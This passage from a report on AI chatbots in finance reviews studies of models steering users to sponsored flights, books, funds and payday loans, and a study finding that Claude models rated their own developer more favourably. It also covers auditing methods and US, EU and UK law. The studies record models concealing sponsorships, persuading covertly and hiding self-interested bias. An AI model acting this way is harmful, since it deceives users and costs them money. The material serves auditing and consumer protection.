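The researchers wrote the chatbot's instruction, so the results show how people respond to a biased chatbot, not how often banks use one. A bank could also steer customers less directly, such as by giving the chatbot a list of products that leaves out cheaper competitors. Companies have an incentive to steer customers because many automated investment services earn money from their own companies' funds and from moving customers' spare cash into accounts that pay below-market interest (*Agentic AI*, 2026).

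### Whether models go along with a sponsor

A seller's influence also depends on whether the model follows a prompt to favour the seller's products. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at about half the price.

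Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures depend partly on how the answers were classified. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten newer open models, and the sponsored rate for the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three models classified them.

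Chatbots also recommended sponsored flights more often to wealthier users. Wu's models did so 64.1% of the time for users whose messages suggested they were well off, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed disadvantaged. In tests by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of cases when the user had $500 and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, so the model was responding mainly to what the user could afford.

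An extra $700 for a flight hurts a rich customer less than a poor one. But investment fees are usually a percentage of the amount invested, so an unnecessary 1% fee costs $5 on savings of $500 and $2,000 on $200,000. If a model treated funds as it treated flights, it would steer customers to the expensive fund most often when they had the most money to lose from the higher fee.

Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. They did not misstate the facts about either flight, but on average they left out the sponsorship in 65% of these cases and the price in 21%. Claude Opus 4.5 never or almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it almost always left out the sponsorship.

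The test closest to household finance involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models shown in the results promoted them at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0% to 1% of cases. In the repeat by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 attempts. A program counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans as promotion, so it could also count a warning against them, but a manual check suggested this was rare.

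### A "Sponsored" label on a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a label, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, in a more realistic shop. In the experiment, 2,012 regular ebook readers chose from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, using a search engine or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

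Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below shows the average share of these guesses that were right, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
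| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade. The warning and labels reduced it by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would leave people choosing sponsored books more than twice as often as with the search engine. (The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the participants may have differed slightly.)

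Labels on sponsored books may have had so little effect because they don't show readers that the descriptions of competing books are biased. In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books, while they described the others flatly and added caveats. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these differences.

The harm to shoppers was small, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1, and persuasion did not significantly change how many kept it. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues show that a chatbot can redirect an open-ended choice, and the fund experiment shows that it can even lead people to an option that is certainly worse.

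*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers for some US users in February 2026. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), both OpenAI and Microsoft promise that sponsored content won't influence their chatbots' answers. If they keep that promise, the most relevant row of the table is the one with neutral descriptions, where the effect was small.

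### Preferences without a sponsor

A chatbot can favour particular products even without instructions from a seller. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recommend shares, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts. They used 16,200 prompts that varied details such as budget, timeline and attitude to risk, and sent each one to every model five times.

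Microsoft was among the top three shares by amount invested for all seven models, and Apple was in the top two for six of them. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of the money for shares into Apple. GPT-4o included Microsoft in about 83% of its answers about shares.

The paper summarises such concentration with the Gini index. If a model recommends n different products, and x(i) is the number of recommendations for the i-th product, counting from the least popular, then

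Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) × x(i) / (n × Σ x(i)).

A score of 0 means equal treatment, and the models averaged above 0.9. But the formula includes only products the model recommended at least once. A model that recommended just two funds, 50 times each, would score 0. If it also recommended eight other funds once each, its score would rise to 0.73, even though its advice would be more varied. The specific shares of money and recommendations are therefore more informative than the index.

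Concentration is also not always a mistake. Apple and Microsoft are among the world's largest companies, so a fund that tracks the whole market holds a lot of both. The models also favoured Vanguard funds, and someone who follows that advice may end up with a cheap, diversified one. But putting almost a third of one's shares in a single company is harder to defend.

Newer work confirms that models have preferences, but these differ between studies. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that most models preferred large companies and often stuck to their first judgement despite evidence against it. Most also preferred contrarian strategies, which bet against recent price movements, whereas Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) found a preference for recent winners.

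### Where a learned preference comes from

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows that how often a brand appears in training data only partly explains whether models recommend it. In September and October 2026, Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and then pick one. The models most often named Chase when asked for a bank, but most often chose Ally when asked which bank they would pick. The favourite changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from the market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand.

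Parikh then examined three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, had the largest effect. It raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training data contained almost no examples of such choices. In 260,000 pairs for one model, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times.

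Other models had helped decide which answers were better, and Parikh suspects that they passed on their preferences for brands. GPT-4o had rated the training data for one of the three models, and training moved that model's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. So a chatbot can come to favour a bank without any bank paying for it or its developer intending it. But the questions were very short, and a customer who describes their needs might get a different answer.

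Models may also favour the company that built them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with prompts in which a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini was slightly less favourable when the company was Google, its own developer.

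Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Some answers may have treated the question as one about the named company, which could make a different estimate reasonable. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of models. The results are still relevant to investors because the company with an interest in the answer had not asked for favourable treatment.

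### Finding out which kind it is

An auditor who finds that a bank's chatbot favours the bank's own fund can send the same questions to the underlying model without the bank's instructions. If the preference disappears, the instructions caused it; otherwise it probably came from training. The bank may have done some of that training, so the auditor should also test the developer's original version.

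Auditors learn more by changing one detail at a time, because they can then tell which detail affects the chatbot's recommendation. They can swap the names of two funds but leave the fees in place to test whether the name matters, or change only which fund pays the bank a commission to test whether the commission matters. This works like an audit study of race, and each test must likewise be repeated.

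### Remedies for instructed favouritism

Removing the instruction is the most direct remedy. Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals, having outsiders audit the prompts, and limiting the persuasive techniques a shopping chatbot may use. Auditors also need to test the chatbot's answers, because a company can steer customers through its product list or the model's training, which inspecting the prompts would not reveal.

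Instructing a model to act only in the customer's interest is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues tried this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in some cases over 90% of the time. A firm that relies on such an instruction should test it on the model it uses, even if the law already requires the firm to act in the customer's interest.

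Greubel and colleagues propose a dominance screen, which stops a firm from recommending dominated options. In the example with a threshold of $199, the software would block fund A for someone contributing $300 a month, unless the firm recorded a reason specific to that customer. The check is easy to run and needs no judgement about risk, but it catches only the clearest cases. It would miss a fund that costs twice as much but holds slightly different shares, because that fund is not strictly dominated. Unusually low customer satisfaction could prompt a further review, though misled investors in the experiment were only slightly less satisfied.

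Customers can also partly protect themselves. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. This cut the ten open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table may have contributed little, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4%. The cheapest fund is harder to identify when there are two kinds of fee, so an investor should state the planned contribution and ask for each fund's total cost as an amount of money. A person desperate enough to consider a payday loan is unlikely to write such a prompt, so protecting them falls to the developer and the firm.

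In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, stricter limits on advertising can lead a company to offer some users a worse chatbot, because adverts pay for the quality of the service even though they make answers worse. This argument is stronger for labelled adverts beside an answer than for biased financial advice, where the customer may lose far more than the service is worth.

### Remedies for learned favouritism

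Disclosure does little to address favouritism that a model has learned, because there is no sponsor to name and the firm may not know about the preference. General instructions to be fair have not worked well either. Zhi and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, which reduced the Gini index by only 0.02 on average.

Giving the model comparable facts about each product looks more promising. Chu and Hou had three models choose among ten skincare products, one from a famous brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had identical details, the models chose the famous brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand was clearly better, they chose the famous one less than 5% of the time. Brand mattered mostly as a tiebreaker, so a financial chatbot that is given each product's fees, interest rate and conditions may rely less on the name. A firm could also hide the names until the model has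 ranked the products.

The facts have to come from a source that sellers can't manipulate. In the same study, adding scientific-sounding claims to an invented brand's description, without changing the product, led the models to choose that brand 73% of the time. Customers also can't assume that a chatbot will look up current details. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search for all 42 categories, but it answered every question without searching.

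An investor with a question about an AI company can ask a model from a different developer. This helps less with banks and funds, because models from different companies often favour the same ones.

Developers could also change the preference inside the model. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) studies whether adjusting a single neuron, one of the model's internal units, can move an investment preference to a chosen level. A developer could use such a method to remove favouritism, but a company could use it to favour its own products without leaving an instruction for an auditor to find.

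## Which rules apply to model-based lending and advice

US lenders remain liable if a model treats applicants differently by race, but since July 2026 the main federal credit regulator has recognised only intentional discrimination as illegal under the main credit law. Lenders don't have to follow the EU's strict rules for credit-scoring AI until December 2027. For investment advice, the US and UK mostly apply the rules they wrote for human advisers, which fit a bank's chatbot better than a general-purpose one like ChatGPT.

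### What US lenders may not do

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Lenders also can't penalise people for receiving public assistance or for using their consumer credit rights. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, writes the detailed rules in Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation applies to business loans and mortgages as well as consumer credit, and it covers every aspect of a loan. A lender that charged Black applicants the higher rates GPT-4 Turbo recommended would therefore break the law even if it approved them all.

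Age is a partial exception. A scoring system may use age if it meets the regulation's statistical criteria, but it may not count old age against an applicant. Any other system is "judgmental" and may use age only to assess something relevant to creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last. A general-purpose model that nobody has validated on the lender's own customers is probably judgmental. GPT-4 Turbo's higher rates for 70-year-olds would be hard to defend under either standard.

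### Reasons for a refusal

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires it to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score, or citing internal policy, is not specific enough. The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not change this section.

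The reasons a lender gives for a decision must be the ones that actually led to it, even when the model is complicated. A lender that relies on a language model's explanation of why the model made a decision risks breaking the law, because that explanation may not give the actual reasons.

If a lender offers a higher interest rate than the applicant asked for and the applicant accepts, ECOA doesn't treat the offer as a refusal, so the borrower may never receive the specific reasons for the higher rate.

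### The end of the federal effects test

From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact (when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without adequate justification). A lender could defend a rule with unequal effects by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful rule would have worked as well.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the disparate-impact test. The rule followed a 2025 executive order to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible and had an effective date of July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under the new text, a neutral criterion is illegal only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming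 a protected group. American Banker (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces ECOA, stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August.

The legal dispute is about what Congress meant by discrimination "on the basis of" race. The CFPB argues that these words concern a lender's motives, because ECOA has no language about effects. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report in which senators told courts they were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices.

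A 2015 Supreme Court decision makes the CFPB's reading harder to accept. The court held that two sections of the Fair Housing Act allow disparate-impact claims. Only one has language about effects. The other covers home loans and is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB replies that the two housing sections are closely connected, whereas no part of ECOA mentions effects.

Courts will make the final decision, and they don't have to defer to the CFPB. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Boston on October 29. Borrowers can also sue lenders directly and argue that ECOA still covers disparate impact.

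Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state law. New York and Illinois both allow disparate-impact claims over credit, according to Greenberg Traurig, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule.

### A lender whose model never sees race

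A lender that leaves race out of the prompt may still be breaking the law, depending on how a proxy for race entered the decision, what kind of loan it is and where the borrower lives.

| What happens | ECOA, as the CFPB reads it | Fair Housing Act (home loans) and states such as New York |
|---|---|---|
| The lender uses neighbourhood in order to avoid Black applicants | Illegal | Illegal |
| The model responds to names as signals of race, and the lender doesn't know | Unclear, because nobody intended it | Probably illegal if it causes a substantial gap, since a name has no business justification |
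| The model uses a neutral fact that predicts default but lowers Black approval rates | Legal | Legal only if the lender can justify it and no less harmful method would do |

The middle row is the most important for language models. A lender may not want to discriminate, and it is not obvious that anyone intended a model's response to a name. If an audit reveals the problem and the lender keeps using the model anyway, a court might infer intent from that choice. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical gaps alone can't prove intentional discrimination. It declined, leaving courts to decide what evidence is enough.

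This could discourage lenders from testing their models, since the results might later be used against them. Regulation B offers some protection through its self-testing privilege, which keeps certain results out of legal proceedings if the lender corrects any likely violation. The privilege covers tests that create new information, not analysis of existing loan files. An audit that runs invented pairs of applications through a model probably qualifies, but a comparison of past approval rates doesn't.

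Lenders also asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race from names and addresses to check their own decisions. The CFPB gave no specific answer. Outsiders will have less information about small-business lending because a separate CFPB rule in May removed interest rates and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report.

States have already acted against lenders over proxies. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. That rate is neutral and might well predict repayment, so under the CFPB's new reading the same claim would need evidence of intent.

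### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as "high-risk". Fraud detection and lending to companies are exempt. The classification depends on what the system is for, so it covers language models as well as logistic regressions. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit scorer becomes a "provider", the Act's term for a developer, and has heavier duties than a user.

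The provider must test the system before putting it into use, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must also check the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify whether to use equal approval rates, equal error rates or calibration, so each provider must choose its own fairness measure.

For human oversight, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The lender must choose overseers with the training and authority to do this, but a person doesn't have to decide every loan. The Act also requires providers to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Even so, a lender could meet the formal requirement with a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the system.

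The EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier for European lenders to measure gaps between ethnic groups, which requires some information about ethnicity.

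Borrowers have some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A newer consumer credit directive, which doesn't cover mortgages, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026.

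### Where general information becomes advice

A chatbot that explains what an index fund is gives information, while one that tells a particular person to put $50,000 into a named fund looks much more like an adviser. The US and the UK both distinguish information from advice, but they set the boundary in different places.

In the US, anyone paid to advise others about securities, such as shares and funds, may count as an investment adviser. Advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests first and disclosing conflicts fully. Brokers have a narrower duty to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security. Publishers are exempt if their advice is genuine and impersonal, like a newspaper's share tips. A general chatbot resembles a publisher when it gives everyone the same explanation, but less so when it tailors its answer to a user's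 age, savings and goals. It is unclear how courts would classify it. Advice on budgeting or ordinary savings accounts is mostly outside these rules, because it doesn't concern securities.

UK law does not regulate general advice, such as whether to hold shares or bonds. For most authorised firms, regulated investment advice means a personal recommendation, which the firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. For a business without authorisation, the definition is wider and can cover advice on the merits of a particular investment even if it isn't personal. A chatbot developer without authorisation therefore can't assume that it is outside the rules just because it never asked about the user's finances. It might still argue that it was not in the business of giving investment advice, or that it only supplied a tool.

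An authorised UK firm must act in its client's best interests and check that a personal recommendation is suitable. The FCA has also created targeted support, an option between information and full advice. Its rules, published in December 2025 with effect from April 2026, let authorised firms make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. A bank with the right permission could offer targeted support through its chatbot, but that permission doesn't cover a general chatbot whose developer has no authorisation.

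UK and US regulators have favoured applying existing rules to AI advice over writing a separate rulebook. The FCA said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. In June 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposal that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. Their existing duties still apply, and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

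### When a chatbot recommends its owner's costlier fund

Suppose a saver with $50,000 asks a chatbot for a cheap index fund. The chatbot recommends its owner's fund, which charges 0.6% a year, although another fund tracks the same index for 0.1%. If the index returns 5% a year, the saver will have about $118,300 after 20 years instead of $130,200. The recommendation costs the saver about $11,900 and doesn't reduce the risk.

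Who is responsible depends first on who owns the chatbot.

| Owner | Main duty | Who could take action |
|---|---|---|
| US investment adviser | Put the client first and disclose conflicts fully | The SEC or a state regulator; the client, mostly under state law |
| US broker | Act in the customer's best interest, considering costs and alternatives | The SEC or FINRA; the customer, usually through arbitration |
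| Authorised UK firm | Recommend only suitable investments and act in the client's best interests | The FCA; the client, through the Financial Ombudsman Service or a court |
| Developer of a general chatbot | Not mislead consumers; an adviser's duties only if the law treats it as one | Consumer protection agencies; financial regulators if it needed authorisation; the user, under ordinary civil law |

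A firm can't avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about fares, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The decision doesn't bind US or UK courts, but financial regulators in both countries also hold firms responsible for the tools they use. If a bank bought the model from another company, the bank would normally still be responsible to the customer and could then try to recover any compensation from its supplier.

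A higher fee alone does not prove a breach, because a costlier fund can offer better service or a different mix of investments. The case is much stronger here because the two funds track the same index. The saver or regulator would need the full conversation, including what the saver said about their needs, and the fees of both funds on that date. They would also need to show which other funds the firm could reasonably have considered. To claim compensation, the saver would usually have to show that they bought the fund because of the recommendation and lost money as a result.

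The chatbot's instructions, its list of products and the firm's payment records would show whether the firm had steered the saver deliberately. Proof of intent could increase the penalty, but a regulator wouldn't always need it, because a broker or adviser can breach its duty through carelessness. A preference that the model learned in training is therefore not a complete defence. An unintended racial gap in lending, by contrast, is legal under the CFPB's reading of the law.

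Disclosing a conflict of interest might not protect the firm either. US brokers must also meet their duty of care, and UK firms must make suitable recommendations whatever they have disclosed. These safeguards are useful because warning investors about the bank's interest made no significant difference in the fund experiment.

The saver would have the weakest case against a general chatbot's developer. They would first have to show that the developer owed them a duty, and the developer probably warns users in its terms of use against relying on the answer. In the UK, they also usually could not take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which mainly covers authorised firms.
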